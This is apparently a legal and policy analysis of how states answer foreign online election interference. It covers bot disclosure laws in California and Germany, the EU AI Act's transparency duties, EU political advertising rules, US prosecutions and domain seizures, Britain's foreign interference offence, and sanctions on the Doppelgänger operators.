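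Domestic media and paid advertising arguably still matter more than most foreign posts. Newspapers, broadcasters and parties have names, addresses and large audiences in the target state. Spanish rules bar parties from buying advertisements on web platforms in the run-up to the vote, according to Castejón Rico's *¿Pueden los partidos hacer publicidad en redes durante la jornada de reflexión* (2026). Platforms can enforce such a rule in advance because they know who is paying and can refuse political advertisements on a fixed date. Some countries also ban foreigners from buying political advertising at any time.

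Ferrara's findings give this reply some support. If a foreign campaign has little reach until local people repeat it, stopping the national media from repeating it on the last day may limit the damage. But the evidence comes from one election on one platform, and the leak may have failed in France for other reasons.

The reply works better for campaigning than for polls. A party that cannot advertise on the last day loses publicity that an Australian website cannot replace, but readers whose newspaper cannot print a poll can find the same figures with a short search. Spain could ban polling firms from supplying foreign publishers, but this would restrict research as well as publication, and a firm outside Spain could still run the polls. It would be simpler to let Spanish media publish the polls with details of the pollsters' methods.

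Legislators who keep a ban on campaigning could limit it to paid advertising, broadcasters and parties, and leave ordinary voters free to talk. They could also let candidates answer allegations that appear shortly before or during the silence. Without that exception, an operator has good reason to release damaging material in the last hours before the silence begins, as happened to Macron.

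## Using bot disclosure laws

Bot disclosure laws require automated accounts, or the AI systems people talk to, to reveal that they are not human. Unlike election silence rules, they apply all year and do not require an official to decide whether a post counts as campaigning or when it appeared. California passed the best-known example in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. In more than seven years, nobody appears to have enforced it against an election campaign or anyone else.

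### What California's law prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law, sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code, also requires that the user aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or "to influence a vote in an election". A prosecutor has to prove each of these elements.

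California's law defines a bot as an online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. The statute does not specify how much human work would exempt an account. An account with 100 posts would probably still be a bot if an employee typed five of them, but probably not if the employee typed 40. The law does not cover accounts that people run entirely by hand, as Matryoshka's may be, however deceptive they are.

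The statute also counts companies and governments as persons. Read literally, this definition could make a post sent by a company's software "the result of a person", namely the company. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate. The broad definition does help election officials, because a foreign government agency that uses a bot can break the law just as an individual can.

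Whether the law applies depends on where the reader is. It does not mention citizenship, residence or the operator's location, so it covers a bot run from another continent if the bot addresses someone in California. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) warned businesses that they may struggle to tell which of their users are in the state.

The communication must also take place on a public-facing website or application, which includes social networks but not ordinary telephone calls. In January 2024, political consultants allegedly used an AI tool to imitate President Joe Biden's voice in calls urging New Hampshire residents not to vote in a primary. If someone made the same calls to Californians, prosecutors would need a different law.

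The requirement that a bot deceive people about both who is speaking and what is said excludes more cases than any other requirement. A bot that poses as a nurse in Fresno and shares an accurate newspaper report about a candidate misleads readers only about who is speaking. If it instead claims to have been turned away from a polling station that was open, it deceives them about both. A prosecutor could argue that the invented nurse is part of the content, since readers may trust a message because of who seems to have written it. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

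The same requirement probably excludes the simplest kind of amplification. The law firm Steptoe describes Devumi, a company that sold followers, likes and views. *The New York Times* reported in January 2018 that Devumi had created at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had more than 200,000 customers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures or other personal details of real Twitter users. An account that only follows a politician or likes a post mainly raises a count, so a prosecutor would have trouble identifying any content that deceived a reader.

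A person who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the bot law, as long as the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and designed so that the people the bot addresses will notice it. An account labelled as a bot can therefore post any number of false stories about a candidate without breaking that law, though according to the law firm Cooley, disclosure does not protect the user from other laws.

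The statute also defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States for most of the previous year. This threshold does not limit where the law applies, because the term appears in only one other place, an exemption for the companies that provide such platforms. A bot on a small local forum can therefore break the law. Facebook has no duty under the law to find or label bots, and an election official cannot use the statute to demand that it do so.

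### From the invented case to Romanian voters in California

The invented campaign fails the location test because its 3,000 accounts address voters in an EU member state. It does not matter that the platform's parent company is American. The law could apply only to messages the campaign directed at voters who were in California. Even then, it would not cover the true reports about the candidate or any account that employees mostly ran by hand.

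Voters who live abroad present a harder case. Romanian citizens can vote at polling stations in other countries, including the United States. Suppose an operator in country B runs one automated account that poses as a Romanian living in Los Angeles. Before a Romanian presidential election, the account messages 2,000 Romanian citizens in California and falsely tells them that the consulate has cancelled voting.

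The operator uses an automated account that poses as a person to lie to readers in California and keep them from voting in a Romanian election. California's statute refers to "an election" without limiting it to American ones, so on its wording the operator has broken the law.

A defendant could reply that California's legislators were thinking of their own voters and that foreign elections are a matter for the federal government. The state could answer that it is protecting people on its territory from deception, whichever country they vote in. The state's argument seems better, but a prosecutor with limited time might not want to be the first to test it. A Romanian election official could not bring the case and could only send the evidence to California's attorney general or a local prosecutor, hoping that one of them would pursue it.

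The operator could also avoid the problem by having the account send its 2,000 readers an accurate article about a candidate's tax dispute instead. The account would still be pretending to be a neighbour, but the prosecutor could no longer show that it deceived readers about the content.

### What the penalty could be

The bot law has no penalty clause of its own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected prosecutors to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. For the Romanian case, if the bot sends each reader five messages, the possibilities are:

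| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The account | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each person it misleads | 2,000 | $5 million |
| Each message | 10,000 | $25 million |

California would probably never collect these penalties. The Unfair Competition Law applies to business acts and practices. A contractor that runs bots for money is arguably conducting a business, but a government department or a group of volunteers may not be, so a prosecutor might have no penalty to seek against them.

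The prosecutor would also need to identify the operator and prove its intent. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in 2018 that the words "intent" and "knowingly deceive" make a case harder to prove. Evidence of intent usually comes from internal messages or witnesses, which here would be in country B. A court might infer intent from public posts, since a false story about a cancelled vote is hard to explain innocently, but it would still need to connect the account to a defendant.

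If the operator did not appear in court, a California court might rule without hearing its side, but the judgment would be of practical use only if the operator had assets in the United States. A foreign government could also claim immunity. The platform does have assets in California, but the disclosure law exempts it.

### No known enforcement

No public prosecutor appears to have brought a case under the bot law, and no court appears to have decided a private claim under it. A quietly settled complaint could have gone unnoticed, but a published judgment or announced penalty probably would not have.

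In the closest case, prosecutors had other laws to choose from. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Los Angeles County district attorney sued NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app. The FTC's *NGL Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company sent users computer-generated messages that appeared to come from friends, then sold subscriptions that promised to reveal the senders. Subscribers got only hints, such as the sender's phone type or rough location, and some of the hints were false.

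The alleged conduct resembles what the commercial half of the bot law prohibits. The plaintiffs could also quote the defendants' own messages, evidence that an election official can rarely obtain. One co-founder suggested making the fake questions "way harder to find out we sent them". Yet in the unfair competition claim, the district attorney did not list the bot law among the laws NGL had allegedly broken. The four listed were the state's false advertising law, two federal consumer protection statutes and the federal rule on children's online privacy.

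The complaint does not explain the omission. The messages may not have come from an "automated online account", or the district attorney may have seen no reason to rely on an untested law when violations of other laws were easier to prove. Under the proposed judgment, NGL was to pay $5 million in penalties and restitution, according to *NGL Labs Charged in Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2024).

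Private lawsuits face a different obstacle, because the bot law gives individuals no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that they might instead seek an injunction or restitution under the Unfair Competition Law, but that law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A customer who paid for a subscription because of a bot may meet this test, but a voter who believed one usually won't. Even lawyers who represent paying customers have preferred other laws. Manatt's *Bots Beware* describes class actions over website chatbots under California's wiretapping statutes, which provide fixed damages and lawyers' fees.

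Prosecutors have become more active against AI companies, but over other harms. In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI accountability programme while investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images of people who had not consented, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Kentucky sued the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the first action by a state against an AI chatbot. Both xAI and the company behind Character.AI are American, with known addresses.

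Platforms, meanwhile, have acted against far more accounts than any prosecutor could. Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). The committee describes them as bots, but the Meta report it cites is about fake accounts, some of which may have been run by people.

### Attempts to change the law

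The text of California's bot law has not changed since its enactment in 2018. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 17941* (2026), a copy of the law's main section from the current code, lists only that enactment in its history.

The most serious attempt at reform was Assembly Bill 410, which Assemblymember Lori Wilson, a Democrat, proposed in 2025. By then, chatbots were more fluent and more likely to make false claims about themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes a *WIRED* investigation in which a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi claimed to be a real private chef, although a notice under its picture identified it as AI.

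The bill would have removed the need to prove intent, deception about content, or any attempt to influence a purchase or a vote. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it disclosed that it was a bot in its first message, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation without relying on the Unfair Competition Law. In the Romanian case, counting one violation per reader would bring the total to $2 million, and the operator could no longer avoid liability by sending true articles.

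The amended bill also had a gap that matters for elections, because it covered only accounts whose posts were substantially all the output of generative AI. A program that sends the same prewritten sentence from 3,000 accounts uses no generative AI, so the law would no longer have covered this oldest and cheapest kind of bot. The bill would also have deleted the line exempting platforms, but the Assembly committee understood this change to affect platforms that use bots themselves. The change would not have required Facebook to look for other people's bots.

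The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned in *AB 410* (2025) that new civil penalties could lead to more and longer cases, with potentially significant costs for the state's courts. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and it went no further.

Assembly Bill 1609, which California's governor signed on 28 September 2026, forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off a customer service chatbot as human. It is separate from the bot law, which it leaves unchanged. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law firm Wiley's summary of the session, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), covers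 bills on companion chatbots, toys, advertising and health care, but none that would change the rule on election bots.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243, an earlier California law on companion chatbots, lets injured individuals sue. California can therefore write disclosure rules that somebody can enforce, but it has done so for companies whose customers know which company they are dealing with. Operators of disguised political accounts have no such customers and try to hide their identities.

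### Germany's rule and the EU's AI Act

Germany has a simpler rule in section 18(3) of the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's 16 states that took effect in November 2020. If a social network account looks as though it is meant for a person to use, but a computer program creates and sends its posts, the posts must carry a readable notice that they are automated. The rule covers both text the program generates on the spot and text someone wrote earlier for it to send.

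The German rule does not require intent to deceive or a link to an election. Unlike the Californian law, it would cover the automated accounts in the invented case that repeat true reports, if they addressed German users. It would not cover accounts that employees run by hand. A train company's account that is obviously a timetable service would need no notice, since nobody would take it for a person.

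The treaty also requires social networks to ensure that automated accounts carry the notice. This would help election officials considerably, because the network has the login data and the operator has reason to stay silent. The duty on networks is also the part most at odds with the country-of-origin principle, because it resembles the general duties that Austria could not impose on platforms based in Ireland. The duty on account holders is less vulnerable to challenge under that principle, because a person running a disguised account is not usually offering an online service from another member state.

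The EU's AI Act avoids this conflict because it applies across the Union. Article 50 imposes several transparency duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work.

Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video carry marks that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

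The duty to announce an AI system probably matters least in the invented case, because employees answer the people who reply. The duty about published text is more promising. If a language model writes posts about a candidate, the operator should disclose it. To avoid this, the operator might claim that an employee reads every post before it goes out, but it would also have to show that somebody takes editorial responsibility, which is awkward for an organisation that hides its identity. Article 50 would not apply to ordinary software that copies and reposts a newspaper article, because that software is not an AI system.

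Article 50 binds providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so an AI company with European customers has good reason to comply. But an operator in country B can download a model, run it on its own computers and leave out the marks, and the EU would have as much difficulty collecting a fine as California would.

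Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that year gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks, but did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

| | California's bot law | Germany's media treaty | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Whoever uses the bot | The account holder; social networks must also see to it | Makers of AI systems and, for some content, their users |
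| Proof of intent to deceive | Required | Not required | Not required |
| A script reposting a true report | Not covered | Covered, if the account looks human | Not covered |
| A language model writing false posts | Covered, if the other elements are met | Covered, if the account looks human and the program also sends the posts | Covered, unless a person reviews them and someone takes editorial responsibility |
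| An employee writing and sending posts by hand | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Free speech objections in the United States

An American state that copied the German rule would have to defend it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When Wilson proposed dropping the intent requirement from California's law, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that a general duty to disclose serves no significant interest and is unconstitutional. It argued that many bots only deliver what a person has written.

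Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, worried that legislators would treat all bots alike even though some help the public. Some years earlier, one of its members had built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever a San Francisco Bay Area council had surveillance technology on its agenda. The bot did not hide that it was automated. The group thought the 2018 law had been right to concentrate on deception for money or votes.

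The Assembly committee replied that a disclosure rule doesn't restrict what a bot can say once it has identified itself. It cited a federal appeal court that regards disclosure requirements as usually less burdensome than other limits on speech and reviews them less strictly. Courts are most lenient about factual disclosures in commerce. California relied on that leniency in July 2026 to defend a law requiring AI developers to describe their training data, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state can't use the same defence for bots that argue about elections, because that is political speech.

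Bot disclosure laws could also threaten anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which involved a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A bot label is much less intrusive than a signature because it gives no name. But if an authority wrongly decides that an anonymous critic is a bot, the easiest way for her to clear herself is to show who she is. The likely errors in Ferrara's count of bots suggest that such mistakes would not be rare.

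An operator abroad, such as the one in country B, could not rely on the First Amendment to defend itself. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

A foreign account's readers in California can still claim rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back mail from abroad that it regarded as communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that this burdened the addressees' right to receive the material. A state that blocked all foreign accounts from discussing an election would have to contend with this precedent.

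A label is different because readers still receive the message without having to ask for it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld a federal law that classed certain foreign films as "political propaganda" and required disclosures about them. A California politician who wanted to show three Canadian films argued that the term would damage his reputation. If the government may apply that term to a documentary, a plain notice that an account is automated should be easier to defend, at least when the account's operator is abroad.

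Nobody knows which accounts are foreign until after an investigation, so a law has to apply to Americans too. California's law requires intent and deception, which makes it much easier to defend in court but is also a large part of why it is so hard to use. When software generates the text itself, it is less clear whose speech the law restricts, and American courts have not settled the question.

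### Whether labels change readers' behaviour

People are poor at recognising bots. The Assembly committee cites a study of 1,000 participants in which most could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's. A label therefore gives people information they would probably not have otherwise. Whether they act on it seems to depend on the situation.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as experienced employees. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These were real sales calls, and the disclosure was hard to miss.

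Political messages have produced a different result. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

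Both findings can be right. A customer who learns that the caller is a machine can hang up, while someone who has read an argument may judge it on its merits whoever wrote it. That is reasonable for an argument about policy, but less so for a claim that rests on the speaker's experience, such as a false account of a closed polling station, where a label might matter more.

Labels might also have a stronger effect on amplification than on persuasion. If 3,000 accounts praise a candidate and each is labeled as automated, a reader learns that the apparent crowd is a program. The survey participants saw one message at a time, so the experiment could not measure this effect.

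The wording of a disclosure also matters. In August 2022 NGL added a line to its fake questions indicating that they came from the company's team. One of its founders admitted that readers would not understand from this that a message was automated, and wrote that it "feels like an actual message they can reply to". California requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, which would presumably rule out such a line.

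The Assembly committee accepted that people with bad intentions would probably not label their bots. It argued that labels on bots run by honest operators would still show the public how common bots are and make people more careful. That may be true, but the labels could also lead people to assume that unlabeled accounts are human, which would help operators who ignore the law.

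## Reaching the people and states behind a campaign

An operator abroad can ignore a labelling rule because the target state cannot force it to comply. The target state can instead try to cut the operator off from money, servers and travel, charge it with a crime, or accuse the government behind it of breaking international law.

### The EU's bar on foreign advertisers

Most of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers paid political messages directed at people in the EU, wherever the advertiser is based. Each advertisement must name its sponsor, the person or body on whose behalf it appears. In the three months before a vote, companies may sell advertising about it only to EU citizens, permanent residents who can vote in it, and organisations established in the EU that no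 outsider ultimately owns or controls.

The company selling the advertising relies on the sponsor's declaration. It must question the declaration if the advertisement, the sponsor's identity or the context shows that it is plainly wrong, but it does not have to investigate further. A front company in Madrid with a Spanish director could lie about its real owner and probably still buy the advertising.

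The period is also shorter when a government calls an early election, because the bar imposes no obligations until the election is announced. In Spain in 2026, the bar applied for 55 days instead of three months. Member states may set longer periods.

Most bot campaigns avoid the regulation's main controls because they pay the platform nothing, and the regulation excludes a platform's service when nobody pays the platform to carry the particular message. In the invented case, the 3,000 accounts post for free, so the platform has no duty to ask who the sponsor is or to label the posts.

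The operator is less clearly exempt. A user's post can count as political advertising if a third party pays the user to publish it, and here a client pays the operator. On that reading, the operator is an advertising company that must ask whether its client is European and turn the client away if it is not. An operator that hides its identity will not do this, and the target state cannot force it to. If a government department runs the accounts itself, the activity is "in-house", and only the rules on using personal data to target voters apply.

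### What happened after Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

The regulation had a larger effect than lawmakers intended, because Google and Meta both decided to stop running political ads in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024) announced Google's decision in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, arguing that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply at scale and that Google had no reliable data on local elections across 27 countries. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) gave similar reasons for the company's ban, which took effect on 6 October 2025. Politicians can still post for free on Meta's platforms.

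In principle, the ban closed a route for foreign as well as domestic money. It also removed information, because some platforms limited or closed their archives of political advertisements. In *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) warn of a serious gap until the EU sets up its own archive.

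In Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, most political advertisements disappeared, according to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, but Meta's filters let some through to large audiences. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* follows one Facebook page, Kutyakalandok, which ran 121 advertisements built from five AI-generated videos. Meta removed the advertisements one at a time, and in 96% of the observed cases the page published the same content again by the next day.

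*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), by the European civil liberties group Liberties, describes a Facebook profile created on 30 March under the name Spingler Károly, with a photograph of a Russian businessman. The profile ran at least 34 advertisements supporting the government's positions and attacking the opposition party Tisza. The advertisements cost about €5,000 and reached at least 6.8 million users before Meta removed many of them, or about €0.74 per thousand people reached. Hungary has fewer than ten million inhabitants, so the total may count people who saw several advertisements more than once.

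The photograph does not show that a Russian paid. Most of the cases Liberties collected involve domestic actors, who moved to undeclared advertisements, pages posing as local news, and paid influencers. Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the regulation against sponsors during the campaign.

An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that Facebook advertisements also carried some Russian-backed material despite the ban. Journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, still considered the withdrawal beneficial on balance. That is plausible in Hungary, where the governing party and its allies had dominated paid advertising, but it may not hold where small opposition parties depend on paid advertising.

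### Foreign spending in the United States and foreign posts in Singapore

American law bars foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from giving money to candidates in federal, state or local elections and from spending money to support or oppose them. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, challenged the ban because he wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban, reasoning that a country may exclude foreign citizens from its self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without an opinion.

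The court also read the ban narrowly, leaving foreigners free to spend money on political issues as long as they do not expressly support or oppose a candidate. A foreign campaign could therefore pay to tell Americans that aid to Ukraine is ruining them, as Matryoshka told Spaniards, without breaking this law. Spending on wages and fake accounts might be illegal if the posts asked people to vote for someone, but the operator's accounts are in another country.

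The ban has worked better against foreign money that passes through American companies. In 2019 the Federal Election Commission announced fines against two parties with American addresses over a $1.3 million donation to a group supporting Jeb Bush's presidential bid. The donor, an American company with Chinese owners, paid $550,000, and the group paid $390,000.

Singapore's Parliamentary Elections Act makes it an offence for foreigners to publish online election advertising, whether or not anyone paid for it. The term covers anything online, including a Facebook post, that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party or candidate.

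On 24 April 2025, during Singapore's election campaign, Iskandar Abdul Samad, the treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party PAS, publicly supported an opposition candidate. The next day the authorities ordered Meta to block his post and two others in Singapore. The *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025) attributes the others to an Australian who had given up Singaporean citizenship and a PAS youth leader who had reposted him. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs objected that the posts urged Singaporeans to vote along racial and religious lines.

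PAS at first called the posts personal views. In October it defended them as ordinary cross-border commentary and argued that foreigners should be free to speak if they do not fund, coordinate or direct anyone in Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *MHA's Response to PAS's 15 Oct 2025 Statement* (2025) that foreigners may comment on the country's politics, as foreign media regularly do, but may not try to influence its voters for their own purposes. This distinction is hard to apply because most election commentary is meant to influence someone.

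A European government would struggle to copy Singapore's rule, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive ideas "regardless of frontiers" and the blocked authors were open about their opinions. The rule works fastest against foreigners who do the least to hide, and it would do little against the invented campaign until someone had established that the 3,000 supposed local voters were foreign.

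### American criminal charges

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted 13 Russians and three companies over a campaign around the 2016 presidential election. The best-known defendant was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, whose staff had posed as Americans on social media. According to the indictment, the wider project's monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016. Companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, allegedly funded it.

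The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants used deception to obstruct the agencies that enforce rules on foreign election spending, foreign agents and visas. They did not need to prove that any post was false or had changed a vote, and the posts themselves could have been lawful. Some defendants also faced fraud and identity theft charges over accounts opened in real Americans' names.

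None of the 13 Russians stood trial, but one of Prigozhin's companies, Concord Management and Consulting, hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty. As a defendant, it was entitled to see evidence against it, although nobody from the company had to risk prison. In January 2019, prosecutors told the court that someone had altered material they had given the defence and published it online to discredit the investigation.

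Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, weeks before trial. They argued that a trial could reveal sensitive investigative methods and that Concord, which had no presence in the United States, would face no meaningful punishment even if convicted. They kept the charges against the individuals and the Internet Research Agency.

In November 2022 Prigozhin admitted interfering in American elections, and he died the following August. According to an EU DisinfoLab summary, journalists led by Forbidden Stories then found that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over his influence operations, with 60 agents in Africa and Latin America. The indictment exposed the organisation in unusual detail, but other parts of the Russian state could still use its people and methods.

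The only reported measure that directly interrupted work at the Internet Research Agency's offices was military. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had blocked the agency's internet access on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. The block worked for a day or so, and few election officials could request one. It also meant acting inside Russia without Russia's consent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against enforcing law abroad.

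Prosecutors had a much quicker effect when the money reached an American company. In September 2024 they charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by popular right-wing commentators. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, who said they had been deceived about the money's source. The two employees remained out of reach, but YouTube removed the company's channel and the business closed within days.

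### Seizing domains

A prosecutor can seize a website without catching its owner. An American judge needs only probable cause to believe that criminals used the site's domain name, and can then order the company that administers the name to hand over control. The company that administers .com names is American, so the order works even if the site's operator is in Moscow.

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 domains used by Doppelgänger, some of them imitations of outlets such as Fox News and *The Washington Post*. The department relied on trademark law, because the sites copied the outlets' marks, and on money laundering law, because the operators had sent money from abroad to pay for the domains. Neither ground depends on what the articles said about an election. An official in another country could make the same argument to a prosecutor, as long as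 a local newspaper is among the victims.

Two months earlier the department had used a similar power against automated accounts. It seized two domains that RT-linked operators used to create email addresses for a network of fake X users, and it searched 968 accounts, which X suspended. Seizing the domains also stopped the operators from using them to open more accounts.

Doppelgänger returned despite the seizures. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the commercial threat-intelligence firm Alethea, identifies three new imitation news sites. The operators registered the domains within about an hour and a half on 12 May 2025, eight months after the seizures, but held them until October 2026, before the US midterm elections, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race. They had impersonated the same three outlets before and changed only the endings of the domain names.

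More than 1,000 accounts amplified posts by about 50 fake personas posing as Israelis and French voters. They quoted each post without adding text, then placed the quotation in replies to politicians, sports teams and celebrities, where keyword searches would miss it. Alethea estimates that the accounts made at least 150,000 such posts between 7 and 9 October. About 38,000 were still visible by 10 October, so X's suspensions had removed roughly three quarters of them. Individual posts had attracted little genuine engagement.

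### Britain's foreign interference offence

The United Kingdom has a criminal offence that fits covert amplification better than most. Under section 13 of the National Security Act 2023, prosecutors have to prove three things:

- The defendant engaged in prohibited conduct, which means committing an offence, coercing someone or making a misrepresentation.
- The defendant intended an effect such as interfering with participation in British political processes, or was reckless about causing one.
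- The conduct was for a foreign power or intended to benefit one, and the defendant knew this or reasonably ought to have known it.

A misrepresentation can be about the speaker's identity, and presenting true information in a misleading way can also count as one. The invented operator's fake voters could therefore meet the first requirement even when they share accurate newspaper reports, which California's bot law would not cover. It makes no difference whether a person or a program sends the posts. The third requirement would be the difficult one to meet, because nobody yet knows who paid the operator, and a private client with no connection to a government would not satisfy it.

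The offence carries up to 14 years in prison and can apply to conduct abroad. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to take measures against content that amounts to the offence. Ofcom enforces this duty, so the offence can be of some use against a campaign whose authors never enter Britain.

No court appears to have convicted anyone of foreign interference for online amplification. The first people convicted under the National Security Act took part in a plot that included setting fire to an industrial estate in east London, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. In May 2026 a jury found Chi Leung Wai and Chung Biu Yuen guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service by gathering information on Hong Kong pro-democracy campaigners, but could not reach a verdict on foreign interference charges. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Two men jailed for Hong Kong spying offences* reports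 total sentences of ten and eight years, including four for Wai's misuse of his Border Force job.

Such a case can require a lot of evidence. Police searched more than 20 terabytes of data and used messages from seized phones to show that Yuen was paying the others and passing on requests from Hong Kong. They could get this evidence because the suspects were in Britain. Investigators of the invented campaign would need similar messages from phones in country B.

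In *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks*, Cheema Grubb (2026) counted only what the two men had done after 20 December 2023, when the new offences took effect. Prosecutors therefore cannot use the Act against work that Doppelgänger's staff did before then.

Australia passed foreign interference laws in 2018. It obtained its first guilty verdict in December 2023, according to the Australian Federal Police's *First foreign interference guilty verdict* (2023). The defendant, Di Sanh Duong, lived in Melbourne and had used a hospital donation to cultivate a government minister.

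### Sanctions on operators

Sanctions require less proof than a prosecution and no prior trial. A British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a person was involved in the listed activity. The EU needs a sufficiently solid factual basis, which its courts can review. A listing freezes any assets within the jurisdiction, prohibits people there from supplying the listed person with money or other resources, and usually bans listed individuals from entering. Anyone in the EU or Britain who knowingly breaks the prohibition can face penalties.

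The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency and its partner company Structura in July 2023 for their part in Doppelgänger. The United States sanctioned both in March 2024, and Britain did the same in October 2024. That month the EU created a separate sanctions regime for Russian interference, including in elections, and used it in December to sanction more people involved in Doppelgänger.

The companies kept working after the EU listed them. Alethea found a Doppelgänger network active in October 2026, more than three years after the listing, and attributed it to them with high confidence. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, also reported that Kremlin-linked operatives remained active ahead of Israel's vote. A contractor paid by the Russian presidency does not need an EU bank account, and the agency's clients will not leave because of a listing.

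Sanctions could still affect the agency's suppliers. A European hosting company that rents servers to a listed operator risks a penalty once it knows who the customer is, and the operator then has to find another host or an intermediary willing to hide its name. Correctiv found in 2024 that European companies were still part of Doppelgänger's infrastructure after the listings, so either the companies did not know who their customer was or the authorities did not check. If authorities published server addresses and company names with each listing, hosts would find it harder to claim they did not know.

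Travel bans may bother some employees more than asset freezes. According to Lyndell, the team behind Doppelgänger numbers in the hundreds and includes Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, Russia's leading university for diplomats. A ban could hurt those who hope for a career abroad, but governments have sanctioned only a few senior figures. No public evidence shows that anyone has resigned or refused an assignment because of a ban.

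The EU has gone further with media companies. In March 2022 it prohibited internet providers and broadcasters in the EU from distributing RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. Its General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July, finding it a proportionate response to propaganda for the war. Yet RT's German service still reaches millions of people in Germany through more than 20 copies of its site under other names, according to a Correctiv investigation that EU DisinfoLab summarises. National authorities were confused about who should enforce the ban.

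### Accusing the state itself

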